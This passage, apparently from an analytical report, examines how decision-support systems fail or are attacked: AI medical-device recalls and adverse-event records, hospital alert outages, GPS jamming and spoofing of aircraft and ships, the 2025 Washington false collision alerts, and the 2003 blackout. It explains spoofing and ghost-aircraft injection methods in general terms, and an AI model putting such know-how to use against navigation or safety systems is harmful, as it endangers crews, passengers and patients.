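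Recall records have similar limits. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8%) by August 2024, typically about 15 months after authorisation. Healthcare Brew (2025) reported a separate count of 182 recall events for 60 devices to November 2024. There are more events than devices because manufacturers can recall the same device more than once.

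In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices authorised without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap was smaller and quite uncertain in a statistical model that accounted for other differences. The problems reported most often for recalled devices concerned how people used them (12 devices), the software (11) and the output (10).

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports lower rates of adverse events and recalls for AI devices than for comparable devices without AI. This could be because AI devices are safer, but it could also be because their errors are harder to recognise. The patient and surgeon will usually find out if a hip implant breaks, but if a program overlooks a tumour, it may be months before anyone notices, and they may blame the radiologist. *Tracking the Presence of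 Software as a Medical Device* warns that MAUDE cannot be used to work out how common any type of event is, because events are under-reported.

### Where wrong data enter

An analysis of 266 reports to the FDA of adverse events with machine-learning devices found that 218 (82%) involved data acquisition, the step in which a device collects the information its model will analyse. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) cite this finding in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* as a reason to worry about false data injection.

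In 203 of the 218 reports, however, the device captured no data, mostly because of mechanical faults or other breakdowns. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of all 266 reports. Only 15 reports described data that reached the device with errors, such as distorted images. The finding therefore shows that data-collection equipment often breaks, not that wrong data cause four-fifths of wrong advice.

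Missing data and false data also have different effects. A scanner that stops halfway through an examination causes delay and perhaps a second dose of X-rays, but the staff know they have no result. They have no such warning when a reading is false but believable. Only 18 of the 266 reports (7%) involved problems with how people used the devices, but 10 of those 18 events harmed a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 device problems.

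There is good reason to expect attackers to target a model's inputs. The model cannot examine the patient itself, so it analyses whatever data it receives. That data often comes from equipment that other companies make and maintain, such as cameras, glucose meters, phones and hospital image servers. An attacker who controls one of these can feed the model false data without breaking into the device that runs it. Mitra and colleagues give the example of software that screens for eye damage from diabetes. It relies on a retinal camera that comes with a computer running Windows 7, an old operating system with known vulnerabilities.

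They also cite a study of 966 medical products that found 993 vulnerabilities, 160 of them with publicly available methods of attack. In their own desk analysis of 15 machine-learning devices, they judged 11 susceptible to false data injection. These figures count opportunities for attack, not actual attacks on patients. Most of the 993 vulnerabilities were in health IT software, and exploiting one wouldn't necessarily let an attacker change clinical advice.

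To check whether manufacturers had assessed such risks, Mitra and colleagues then examined the public summaries that manufacturers submit to the FDA before selling a device. For over 65% of machine-learning devices, the summary either did not mention a security assessment or described a method that the researchers considered inadequate. No summary before 2014 mentioned a security assessment, but mentions have become more common since.

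This is limited evidence that the devices weren't properly assessed, because a manufacturer may have carried out a thorough assessment and left it out of a short public document. The figure also combines missing assessments with inadequate ones, and researchers who are proposing their own method judged which were adequate. Still, a hospital that relies on the public summaries can't tell whether most of these devices had a proper security assessment.

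### When a hospital loses the tool

An attacker can also do harm by making a system unavailable. Ransomware, for example, locks a hospital's files until the hospital pays. In its *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026*, ECRI, a US nonprofit that investigates problems with medical technology, ranks the misuse of AI chatbots first and being unprepared for a "digital darkness" event second. Such an event is a sudden loss of electronic systems and patient data. The ranking reflects ECRI's priorities and doesn't measure how many patients these events harm.

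The harm from losing decision support is hard to measure separately because a large outage usually disables other systems too. Doctors may lose access to test results, medication lists and each other's notes as well as alerts. A rise in patient deaths during a ransomware attack shows how dangerous the whole disruption was, but not how many of those deaths working alerts would have prevented.

An alert's effect is easier to isolate when only that alert fails. At Brigham and Women's, the lead alert stopped for two-year-olds but kept working for children aged one, three and four. If lead testing fell only among two-year-olds, the missing alert would be the likely cause. Wright and colleagues counted alerts, not lead tests or cases of poisoning, so they can't tell whether anyone was harmed. Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing, and some doctors would have ordered the test without a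 reminder.

Hospitals could estimate how many dosing errors a tool normally prevents by recording how often clinicians make them while it is switched off for a planned upgrade. The estimate would be too low for a surprise attack, because staff can prepare for maintenance by printing medication lists and postponing risky procedures.

### Whether attacks are rare or just unrecorded

None of the failures described here is a confirmed case of someone deliberately altering clinical advice. But the studies were designed to classify malfunctions, injuries and recalls, not to find attacks, so they can't reliably show how many attacks occurred. Even a dedicated search could miss attacks that hospitals had recorded as faults.

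The best evidence that attacks are rare comes from the malfunctions that investigators could explain. At Brigham and Women's, Wright and colleagues had access to the source code, the logs and the developers, and traced three of the four malfunctions to ordinary accidents: a changed code, a careless upgrade and a restarted server. Since such accidents are common, a new malfunction is probably an accident too. An attacker who wants money also has easier options, such as ransomware, than secretly changing a dosing rule.

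The fourth failure shows that an attack might leave little trace in the records. Brigham's engineers were supposed to write down every change to an alert and the reason for it, but the lead alert had no entry after 2006. An automatic log showed that someone had changed the rule several times, but a software fault made it impossible to tell when or in what order. The researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find the two stray conditions, which concerned the child's sex and smoking status. Neither condition had a value to match, so the rule never applied to anyone. Someone later removed the conditions, also without a note.

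Wright and colleagues suggest that an engineer meant to edit a different rule and picked this one by mistake. That is by far the most plausible explanation, but an employee who wanted to disable the alert could have left the same traces.

An investigator can misread even a log that works properly. Kirkendall, Ni and colleagues (2019) describe the difficulties they had with hospital data in *Data Challenges With Real-Time Safety Event Detection And Clinical Decision Support*. A nurse on a busy ward may give a drug and record it much later, so the system stores one time for the action and another for the entry. An investigator who confuses the two could conclude that the nurse was responding to a false alert that appeared only after the drug was given. Routine work can also look suspicious. When nurses prepare an infusion pump, they briefly run it fast, which looks like a dangerous dose in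 the data.

Reports to regulators have even less detail. The FDA sorts its adverse event codes into seven categories, which cover the device problem, the component involved, the effects on the patient and the investigation. None is specifically for intent. A reporter can mention tampering in a more specific code or in the written description, but only if someone suspected it.

An attack on one hospital might appear as a cluster of similar failures in the same place and week. But none of the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues examined included the location of the event, and 32% lacked the date. Sometimes the manufacturer couldn't investigate because the user didn't reply or refused to help. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 9 of the 18 devices with reports marked "insufficient information", compared with 34 of the other 885. They suggest that such reports may conceal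 serious malfunctions.

A simple calculation shows how much the quality of investigation matters. Suppose that investigators review $n$ reports, that they would recognise an attack with probability $d$, and that they find none. With 95% confidence, the share of reports that are really attacks is then at most about

$$\frac{3}{n \times d}$$

With 1,000 reports and investigators who recognise every attack, the limit is 0.3%. If they recognise only one attack in 20, the limit is 6%, or 60 reports. The calculation doesn't cover attacks that nobody reported in any form.

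The existing records support the claim that accidents are common, but they are not enough to set a useful upper limit on how common attacks are. To find out whether attacks are rare, researchers could take a random sample of unexplained malfunctions and examine the devices, logs and backups for tampering. If they checked 300 cases with methods that reliably detect tampering and found none, attacks would probably make up less than 1% of such malfunctions. Hospitals would have to preserve the evidence first, and an intruder may already have deleted it.

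In August 2026, ECRI expanded its Problem Reporting Network, which has collected reports on medical devices since 1972, to cover errors and near misses involving AI. Clinicians can report a suspected error for free and in confidence, even if someone caught it before it reached a patient. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. The network could fill part of the gap left by MAUDE, which is limited to medical devices. Many AI tools in hospitals, such as programs that write up consultations, may not count as devices.

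ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are shares of respondents, so they don't measure how often AI tools make mistakes.

The new reporting network depends on someone noticing that an output is wrong, which is least likely when a warning is missing or a false value looks normal. It will also miss errors that staff choose not to report. ECRI blames under-reporting on complicated systems and on workplaces where staff don't feel safe raising concerns, according to TechTarget. Staff can, however, report a wrong output without knowing whether an attacker caused it. If the hospital keeps the original input, the software version and a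 record of recent changes, ECRI's investigators can look for signs of either an attack or an accidental fault.

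## Satellite-navigation interference and false warnings in aircraft and ships

Deliberate interference with decision support is common enough in aviation to be counted, but hard to find in hospital records. Military units in and around conflict zones transmit signals that disrupt satellite navigation, and these signals also reach passing aircraft and ships. Jamming prevents a receiver from determining its position, while spoofing causes it to calculate a false one.

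In April 2024, an aircraft cleared to land was turning towards a runway at 1,800 feet in clear weather when its ground proximity warning went off. The crew climbed to 6,500 feet without first telling air traffic control, although the published altitude for an abandoned landing there was 2,000 feet. No other aircraft was above them, and they landed safely on the next approach. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from CANSO, an association of air traffic control providers, attributes the event to satellite-navigation interference.

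### From a false signal to a false warning

Most aircraft use GPS, the American satellite navigation system. Each satellite broadcasts the time and details of its orbit, and the receiver uses the signal's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite. The signals are so weak that a transmitter on the ground can easily overpower them. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), the work of 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and others, describes an effective method in which the attacker jams the real signals and broadcasts false ones slightly stronger than the jamming. The receiver detects only the false signals, calculates a position and time from them, and passes these to the aircraft's other systems.

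The flight-management computer, which guides the aircraft along its route, can also use radio beacons on the ground and an inertial system, which tracks position by measuring the aircraft's own movements. But if the GPS position is false, the computer may calculate from the beacons' recorded locations that they are too far away to be received and reject their signals, so they no longer serve as a backup. The aircraft may then drift off course while the cockpit map shows it in the wrong place. Several crews told OPSGROUP that a shifted map had almost led them to land on the wrong one of two parallel runways.

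The aircraft's clock also takes its time from GPS. Pilots and controllers exchange text messages stamped with the time on this clock. If the date is wrong, some ground systems reject the messages as too old or dated in the future, and disconnect the aircraft. The crew then has to use voice radio, which takes up more of the controllers' time.

Basic ground proximity warning systems use radio pulses, so GPS spoofing doesn't affect them, but they detect only the ground directly below. Enhanced systems also warn of hazards ahead by comparing the aircraft's position and altitude with a database of terrain and obstacles. If an aircraft is cruising at 36,000 feet but false GPS data lead the system to calculate an altitude of 3,000 feet, a 5,000-foot mountain ahead in the database will trigger a "Pull up" warning.

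False data can also suppress a real warning, for example by placing an aircraft over the sea when it is approaching a mountain. A false terrain warning can silence the collision-avoidance system, because terrain warnings take priority. A crew could therefore climb suddenly towards another aircraft without getting the usual instructions for avoiding it.

### Why the effects outlast the interference

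A receiver stores each satellite's orbital data to avoid downloading them continually, and replaces them only when their time stamp shows that they are out of date. According to OPSGROUP, this can cause trouble hours after an aircraft has left the area of interference.

Suppose that at noon an aircraft's receiver is using real satellites 1 to 10 when a spoofer starts broadcasting false orbit data for satellites 13 to 20, stamped 5 p.m. The aircraft flies out of the spoofer's range, the receiver picks up satellites 1 to 10 again, and everything looks normal. By 2 p.m., some of those satellites have set and the real satellites 13 to 20 are rising. The receiver keeps the false orbits in its memory because their time stamp is later than the one on the real data, and it combines them with the real signals. At first it can discard the few satellites that don't fit, but eventually they outnumber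 the good ones.

This is a worst case, and receivers differ. OPSGROUP suggests that it explains the erratic track of a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark in August 2024, which encountered spoofing early on and had position errors for the rest of the journey. The reliable fix is a cold restart, which erases the stored data, but most receivers keep the data when they restart on their own.

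The *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) by IATA, the main airline trade association, draws on about 370,000 flights and reports that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover from interference. An airliner flies roughly 400 kilometres in that time. One oceanic control centre told OPSGROUP that the share of its traffic with failed GPS rose from 1% to 3% between January and June 2024.

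### Charts and traffic displays at sea

A modern ship shows its position on an electronic chart system (ECDIS). Its automatic identification system (AIS) broadcasts its identity and position by radio so that other ships and coastal stations can display them. Both systems normally get the position from the satellite receiver, so a false position misleads the ship's own officers and everyone nearby. According to GeoGarage (2026), a blog on marine charts, false position data can also affect the radar and the autopilot.

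An officer who compares the electronic chart with the ship's own AIS position will find that they agree even when both are wrong. The radar picture of a coastline or a bearing on a lighthouse is a better check. In May 2025, after ships' masters reported faults in their GPS, AIS and charts, the European naval information centre MSCIO (2025) advised crews in affected areas to consider non-electronic navigation.

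### What the counts measure

IATA collects data recorded automatically on aircraft, as well as reports that crews choose to file. IATA's *GPS Signal Interference* (2025) summarises the crews' reports. The main counts differ enormously:

| Source | What was counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IATA, aircraft data | Losses of GPS signal | 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 per 1,000 flights |
| IATA, crew reports | Interference that crews reported | January 2023 to September 2024 | 0.77 per 1,000 flights |
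| OPSGROUP | Flights that were probably spoofed, worldwide | 15 July to 15 August 2024 | 41,000 |
| CANSO | Controllers' reports in one region beside a conflict zone | 2024 | 2,653 |

Recorded signal losses rose from 39.9 per 1,000 flights in 2023 to 56.1 in 2024. The 2024 rate was about 70 times the rate of crew reports. The two datasets may cover different airlines, but most losses evidently go unreported. The rate of recorded losses rose by only 2% in 2025, though late data may increase that figure.

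A lost signal is a reasonable sign of jamming, although a solar storm can also cause one. It is a poor measure of spoofing because a spoofed receiver may keep reporting a position without interruption. IATA is still developing a way to identify spoofing in its aircraft data. Crews reported jamming 67% more often in 2025 than in 2023 and spoofing 193% more often, according to AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*. Some of the rise in spoofing reports could come from crews learning to recognise it.

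OPSGROUP estimates that spoofing affected 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day in August. CANSO cites OPSGROUP's report for a figure of more than 3,000 incidents a day, but the report doesn't support this. OPSGROUP's estimate comes from researchers who analysed the positions that aircraft broadcast. Jamming stops these broadcasts or lowers the accuracy rating they carry, whereas spoofing can make aircraft hundreds of kilometres apart appear at the same airport. *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (2026) describes a similar method that looks for abrupt jumps in the broadcast positions. This method would have more difficulty detecting a spoofer who moved the position gradually.

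Of the controllers' 2,653 reports of interference, 799 concerned spoofing. Controllers had to guide 513 aircraft because the crews could no longer navigate on their own, and 50 aircraft deviated from their clearance. Nine of these climbed without coordinating with controllers, and one came too close to another aircraft at about 38,000 feet.

Serious harm is rare compared with the amount of interference. IATA (2026) counted 51 accidents among 38.7 million flights in 2025. If the recorded rate of signal loss applied to all those flights, there were about 2.2 million losses. Even if interference had caused every one of the accidents, that would be about 43,000 losses per accident. But this average includes many harmless losses at cruising altitude, so it is a poor measure of the risk from a false position during an approach in cloud.

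### Terrain warnings that crews no longer trust

OPSGROUP's announcement of its working group, *GPS Spoofing WorkGroup 2024* (2024), stated, "We are starting to get used to ignoring EGPWS warnings", referring to the enhanced ground proximity warning system. The working group later found that false warnings had become routine in affected areas and that crews were reacting more slowly, much as some pilots in the simulator experiments ignored or switched off a false ground alarm. On some flights, warnings continued until landing because the crew couldn't silence them.

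The region in CANSO's guide recorded only 32 ground proximity warnings in 2024, which seems to conflict with OPSGROUP's account. But controllers hear only about warnings that crews mention, and a contaminated system may give a false warning hours later, in another region. The working group's survey, in turn, may overstate the problem because concerned pilots were more likely to take part. About 70% of its 1,997 respondents rated their concern about flight safety as very high or extreme.

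Ignoring a terrain warning can be safer at cruising altitude, where no mountain is high enough to hit. Aircraft at that altitude have little speed to spare for a steep climb, and some crews who responded rapidly lost speed towards a stall. The climb could also injure passengers not wearing seatbelts. Yet some manufacturers' instructions strictly require crews to respond and don't cover every such case.

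OPSGROUP advises crews to prepare before entering an affected area by following the manufacturer's and airline's procedures, disconnecting GPS from the flight-management computer and, if possible, setting the clock to run on its own. If their airline has approved it, crews can also inhibit the look-ahead terrain warnings to prevent false alerts in cruise. OPSGROUP warns that disconnecting GPS from the flight-management computer does not protect the terrain warning system, although many pilots believed it did.

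Inhibiting the look-ahead function adds little risk at 36,000 feet but much more near mountains. Crews have good reason to turn it back on before descending, but the receiver may still hold false data at that point. They can look outside in clear weather, but in cloud they have only the basic warning, which gives less time to react, and any help a controller can give.

### How firmly investigators link ship accidents to interference

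On 10 May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) reports that the ship's AIS position had jumped around beforehand and once appeared about 80 kilometres inland. According to gCaptain, other ships had reported hours of GPS interference in the Red Sea the day before. The tracking company Pole Star Global and other outside analysts concluded that spoofing probably led to the grounding, but Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the shipping company had not publicly confirmed this.

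The jumps are strong evidence that the ship's broadcast position was false, but weaker evidence that the false position caused the accident. An officer who saw the ship appear 80 kilometres inland is unlikely to have steered by that position, although smaller errors between the jumps could have been convincing. To settle the question, investigators would need to know what the chart displayed in the hour before the accident and whether anyone compared it with the radar.

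The link to interference is weaker still for the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn, which collided and caught fire in the Gulf of Oman on 17 June 2025. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* notes that GPS interference was active in the area, and GeoGarage lists the collision among accidents linked to it. But Lloyd's List dates the interference with Front Eagle's AIS to more than 24 hours before the collision. Frontline, the ship's owner, called the collision a navigational incident and promised a full investigation. Citing preliminary information, the UAE's energy ministry blamed a probable misjudgement by one of the ships and did not link the collision to interference, according to MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025).

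A misjudgement doesn't rule out interference, because a wrong display can mislead an officer. The AIS tracks appear to show both ships turning towards each other, but on their own they aren't enough to establish whether interference played a part, because they consist of the same kind of position reports that interference corrupts.

In a third accident, the bulk carrier Meshka ran aground between Denmark and Sweden on 31 May 2025, near the Baltic, where governments have warned shipping about interference with satellite navigation. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MESHKA* (2026) traced the accident to poor voyage planning and did not name interference among the causes. The ship's electronic chart lacked detailed coverage of the strait, so it didn't show the depths or the navigation marks. These findings came from a full investigation, in which investigators interviewed the crew,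 boarded the ship while it was still aground and analysed sound recordings from the bridge.

### Harm to people whom nobody meant to attack

OPSGROUP found no case of anyone deliberately targeting a civilian aircraft. Most of the spoofing came from military units trying to divert drones and missiles or disrupt shipping. In the Black Sea, Russian forces spoofed ships from a disused oil rig, and aircraft overhead received the same signals. When Ukraine destroyed the rig in August 2024, spoofing in the area fell significantly.

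The interference can even come from a friendly government. In UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference*, the engineer Todd Humphreys suggests that Gulf states may be interfering with signals along their own coasts to divert Iranian-designed drones, despite disrupting their own traffic. Police forces also interfere with signals to keep drones away from major events.

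An airline can assess the threat better by asking what false signals could reach its aircraft's receivers, whoever sends them and for whatever reason, than by asking who would attack it. An airline that correctly decides no army wants to harm its passengers could still wrongly conclude that spoofing is unlikely, and so miss the main danger. In the month to 15 August 2024, spoofing affected at least 5,655 flights in the airspace around Cyprus. Staying out of conflict zones isn't enough to avoid interference. On 9 November 2026, suspected jamming affected dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands and nearby (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*).

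The likelihood of an attack is easier to estimate for bystanders than for intended victims. An airline can count how often its aircraft met interference on each route and use the result in planning, somewhat like a failure rate, because the spoofers aren't looking for a way around its defences. However, the interference rate can change within days when a front line or a transmitter moves.

Thousands of flights have survived spoofing that was not aimed at them, but this provides little evidence about how safe an aircraft would be in a deliberate attack. Signals meant for drones often cause obvious errors, such as a displayed position that jumps to a distant airport or a date in the future. Someone trying to mislead a particular crew would avoid these errors. An assurance case therefore needs evidence about both untargeted spoofing and deliberate attacks.

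### What the remedies leave open

Receivers already check whether their satellite signals are consistent with one another. They can identify a single faulty satellite by repeating the check with each one left out in turn. Like the residual test on grid meters, this check misses false signals that all agree.

Newer checks use properties of the signal that are harder to fake. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) proposes looking for a symmetry in signal strengths that satellites spread across the sky wouldn't produce. The method needs no special antenna, but an attacker with several transmitters might still imitate the natural pattern. Detection also helps only if the aircraft then stops using the false data, and OPSGROUP found that crews had no way to isolate the receiver from all the other systems.

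Receivers that use several satellite systems and frequencies would be harder to spoof. Humphreys says that the receivers built into today's aircraft can use only one civilian GPS signal and are 15 years out of date. But OPSGROUP expects the benefit of extra signals to be short-lived, because spoofers can fake those too. They have reason to do so if the drones they are trying to stop also switch to better receivers.

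Inertial navigation needs no outside signal in flight, but its errors grow with time. Many systems built since about 2010 use GPS to correct these errors, so spoofing can affect them. They also calculate a purely inertial position that the aircraft could use instead. An older, self-contained system can start with a wrong position if the crew sets it from a spoofed receiver before take-off. Even a perfect inertial position would not stop all false terrain warnings, because the look-ahead function relies on GPS for altitude.

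Ground beacons provide another independent source of position, and Nick Careen, a senior vice president at IATA, urges governments to keep them until robust alternatives exist (Careen, in *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*). Crews may have to select the beacons by hand, because the flight-management computer selects them using its estimate of the aircraft's position, which may be wrong. Pilots and controllers also need practice with procedures they now rarely use.

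Controllers can help protect a crew that has lost its terrain warning. IATA recommends a ground system that compares each aircraft's altitude, measured by air pressure, with the minimum safe altitude for its location and alerts the controller if the aircraft is too low. The altitude doesn't depend on GPS, but the location has to come from radar or another independent source, because the position a spoofed aircraft broadcasts would be wrong. Some radars use GPS for timing, so they can fail as well.

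Procedures that tell people to look outside depend on someone noticing what is there. The Meshka's crew had good visibility and passed several navigation marks that were missing from their chart. The master noticed the discrepancy only shortly before the ship ran aground. When the chart system sounded a shallow-water alarm, the crew acknowledged it and took no action.

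## Incidents in which fault and attack were hard to tell apart

Analysts can recognise satellite-navigation interference partly because thousands of aircraft encounter it. In a single unusual incident, investigators have much less to compare, and the people affected have to act long before anyone knows the cause.

### False collision alerts in Washington

On 1 March 2025, pilots landing at Reagan National Airport in Washington received warnings about an aircraft that nobody could see. The warnings came from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system whose instructions pilots must follow within seconds. A month earlier, an airliner and an army helicopter had collided near the airport, killing 67 people.

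The collision alerts on flights to Reagan National Airport began at about 6:10 a.m. and ended at about 9:10, according to *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026), which reconstructs the events from public radio recordings and the data that aircraft broadcast. CBS News' *Flights to Reagan National Airport in D.C. received false collision alerts* describes a lull between 8 and 9 a.m., followed by six incidents within 11 minutes. One crew, between 1,000 and 1,200 feet up, told controllers, "We had to dive a little bit." Crews reported seeing nothing outside, and the controllers knew of no other aircraft there.

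Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrats on two House committees, counted ten resolution advisories and three abandoned landings in a letter (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Longo and colleagues identified eight aircraft with resolution advisories and two with only the milder traffic advisories, while CBS News counted at least 12 crews with alerts of some kind. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because one aircraft can receive several advisories. The letter also includes Coast Guard aircraft, whereas the eight aircraft that Longo and colleagues identified were all airliners. All of these counts are far above normal. Hoag and Sirigu, in *DCA TCAS Anomalies Explained*, an analysis by the aircraft-tracking company Aireon, put the usual number of resolution advisories in the area at fewer than three a month.

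An aircraft that receives a resolution advisory automatically broadcasts some details of it. Longo and colleagues found 110 of these messages from the eight aircraft. In 106 of them, the intruder was at 2,300 feet. The other four, all from one aircraft, gave 2,500 feet and were probably garbled. The intruder was typically about 370 metres away, ahead and to the left. It appeared to have an old type of transponder, the device that answers TCAS queries. The transponder apparently reported the intruder's altitude but not its identity.

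Some pilots' descriptions of the intruder did not match the broadcasts. One crew reported "an unknown target descending rapidly", although the broadcast altitude hardly varied. The pilots may have inferred the descent from the instruction to descend. An investigator with only the voice recordings might have spent days looking for a descending drone.

### The FAA's finding and the Secret Service's denial

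The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said the following Monday that it was investigating. At a Senate hearing on 27 March, Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the alerts by improperly testing counter-drone technology. The Navy had apparently used the same frequency band as TCAS, although the FAA had warned both agencies against it. Cruz asked the FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, whether this account was accurate, and Rocheleau replied, "Yes, sir, that is correct," according to FlightGlobal. *Secret Service anti-drone test accidentally sent D.C. flights urgent cockpit alerts* (Funk, 2025) reports that Cruz called the interference inadvertent.

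A Secret Service spokesperson said the agency "did not conduct any drone system testing" in the Washington region on 1 March and had been coordinating with the FAA to prevent interference, according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025). The Navy didn't respond to FLYING's questions.

Larsen and Thompson's letter of 14 April gives more detail, which they attribute to an FAA briefing for congressional staff. The FAA had analysed radio signals and concluded that the Secret Service had activated a counter-drone system at a nearby Defense Department site. The FAA had approved the system on condition that it stay within certain frequencies and use filters to protect neighbouring ones. According to the letter, the Secret Service broke these conditions and failed to notify the FAA that it had activated the system.

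The denial and the letter are partly compatible, because the Secret Service denied *testing* a system and the letter accuses it of *activating* one. Larsen and Thompson themselves asked whether the activation was a test or a response to a suspected drone. But the Secret Service's claim that it was coordinating with the FAA is hard to reconcile with the FAA's reported finding that the agency broke the agreed conditions.

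The FAA later told Reuters that it had pinpointed and corrected the source and that there were no further problems. *US government counter-drone testing disrupted DC flights in 2025* (Shepardson, 2026) repeats this statement and cites a source who said the search had taken days. The alerts had already stopped by Saturday morning, so their end is weak evidence that the FAA corrected the right thing. The FAA's analysis of the radio signals is stronger evidence, but the public knows about it only second-hand. Larsen and Thompson asked for written answers to ten questions by 21 April, including which system was involved. When Longo and colleagues presented their work in February 2026, they said the FAA had still given no official explanation.

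### The case for an injected aircraft

Longo and colleagues argue that somebody injected a "ghost" aircraft into TCAS by transmitting signals that the system treated as replies from a real aircraft. They first rule out faulty equipment on the airliners, because the affected aircraft came from two manufacturers and dated from 2004 to 2021, yet all showed the same kind of intruder over three hours.

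The researchers then used the reported distances to check whether the intruder could have been stationary. If an aircraft measures a stationary object as 400 metres away, the object must be on a circle of that radius around the aircraft, and circles from several aircraft should meet at one point. These circles did not, so either the intruder had moved along with each aircraft or the distances were false.

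The crews had at least three miles' visibility and should have seen a real aircraft that close. It would also have had to keep up with one airliner after another at about 80 metres per second while holding the same altitude. The crews might have missed a small drone, but a drone is unlikely to have flown like this for hours. The remaining explanation is a transmitter on the ground that made its false aircraft appear closer than the transmitter was. Longo and colleagues built such a device and tested it inside a shielded enclosure, where it shifted the apparent distance enough, in their judgement, to explain the Washington data.

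They also estimated the transmitter's position from the directions and distances in the broadcasts. Their best estimate was 892 metres from the centre of a restricted zone around the Naval Observatory, the vice president's official residence. In simulations of this type of attack, the method was typically off by 855 metres, so the estimate is consistent with a transmitter at the Observatory. Shepardson reports that New York magazine had also linked the alerts to equipment there.

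The paper calculates that the restricted zone was 94.1% as likely to contain the transmitter as a circle of the same size around the best estimate of its location. If that circle had a 10% chance of containing the transmitter, for example, the zone would have a 9.4% chance. The researchers' slides overstate this result as a "ninety four percent probability" that the transmitter was inside the zone.

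Longo and colleagues also say that data from the first two aircraft could have narrowed the search to 4.3 square kilometres within 40 minutes. That area is a 33% confidence region, so there is about a two-in-three chance that the transmitter was outside it. If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve, a 95% region would cover about 32 square kilometres, a much larger part of a city, though it could still help a search team.

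### Whether the accounts exclude each other

The FAA's finding concerns where the signals came from, and the reconstruction mainly concerns how they made TCAS report an aircraft that wasn't there. Both can be right if the counter-drone system transmitted signals that looked like replies from an aircraft. The reconstruction also explains why an intruder appeared at the same altitude 106 times out of 110, which Cruz's account does not. Ordinary interference on a shared frequency would probably block or garble replies instead of producing that pattern.

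The reason a counter-drone system would transmit such signals is less clear. Longo and colleagues suggest that it might simulate aircraft to keep real ones out of a protected area, but they point out that drones don't usually carry TCAS, so false traffic would have no effect on most of them. Hoag and Sirigu mention a ground transmitter used for testing as another possible source, and say the question can't be settled from the data. Equipment that doesn't follow the transponder standard might also produce false distances by accident, a possibility that wasn't examined in the laboratory experiment.

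The biggest disagreement is about the word "attack". Longo and colleagues refer to a "live cyberattack" on TCAS, which implies that someone meant to deceive it. Their data show what the aircraft received but can't establish intent, and they acknowledge that finding a transmitter doesn't identify who was responsible. They suggest that a hostile government might place one near the Observatory to cast suspicion on American agencies. That explanation would require a remarkable coincidence if the FAA is right that a counter-drone system was active nearby at the time.

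Most likely, then, government equipment created the ghost aircraft and nobody meant to affect airliners. The public evidence does not show whether the Navy or the Secret Service operated the equipment, or whether they were testing it or using it against a suspected drone.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had announced an advisory on 21 January, less than six weeks before the alerts. *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (CISA, 2025) describes two weaknesses. One lets an attacker make false aircraft appear, and the other lets an attacker disable resolution advisories on aircraft with older transponders. Upgrades can fix the second, but CISA knew of no remedy for the first. It considered both unlikely to be exploited outside a laboratory and had received no reports of either being exploited.

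OPSGROUP cited the advisory soon after the Washington alerts and called a hack unlikely but possible. Longo and colleagues consider the advisory too reassuring and say CISA is updating it. Three of these four researchers had helped report the weaknesses, so they know the system well but also have an interest in showing that the danger is real.

CISA was assessing the risk from attackers, who would have to obtain the equipment and find a suitable place to use it. A government site beside an approach path may already have the equipment and the location, even if nobody there means to affect airliners, as with military spoofing. A safety argument that relies on official limits for government transmitters also needs evidence that their operators comply, for example from radio receivers near the airport.

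### The alarms that stopped before the 2003 blackout

At 2:14 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, stopped working. It gave no sign that it had failed, so the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada*, found that the operators didn't realise the software had failed until more than an hour later.

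The server running the software failed at 2:41. The system automatically moved its programs, including the stalled alarm program, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Automatic messages alerted the company's IT staff, who restarted the servers and saw them running again. The alarms were still not working, but the IT staff didn't ask the operators about them.

Between 3:05 and 3:42, three major power lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected. Other companies phoned the operators about trouble on the network, but the operators' screens didn't show it. The regional coordinator might have warned them, but its state estimator was out of action for much of the afternoon. The estimator's model of the grid didn't include a line's disconnection, so the readings didn't fit the model, a mismatch the residual test is meant to detect. An analyst corrected the problem but forgot to turn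 the automatic calculations back on.

Just after 4:05, the failures began to spread rapidly, and about 50 million people lost power. Many people wondered whether the cause was sabotage. The Blaster computer worm had begun spreading three days earlier, and a group claimed responsibility for the blackout in al-Qaeda's name. The task force's security investigators found no evidence that attackers or the worm had contributed.

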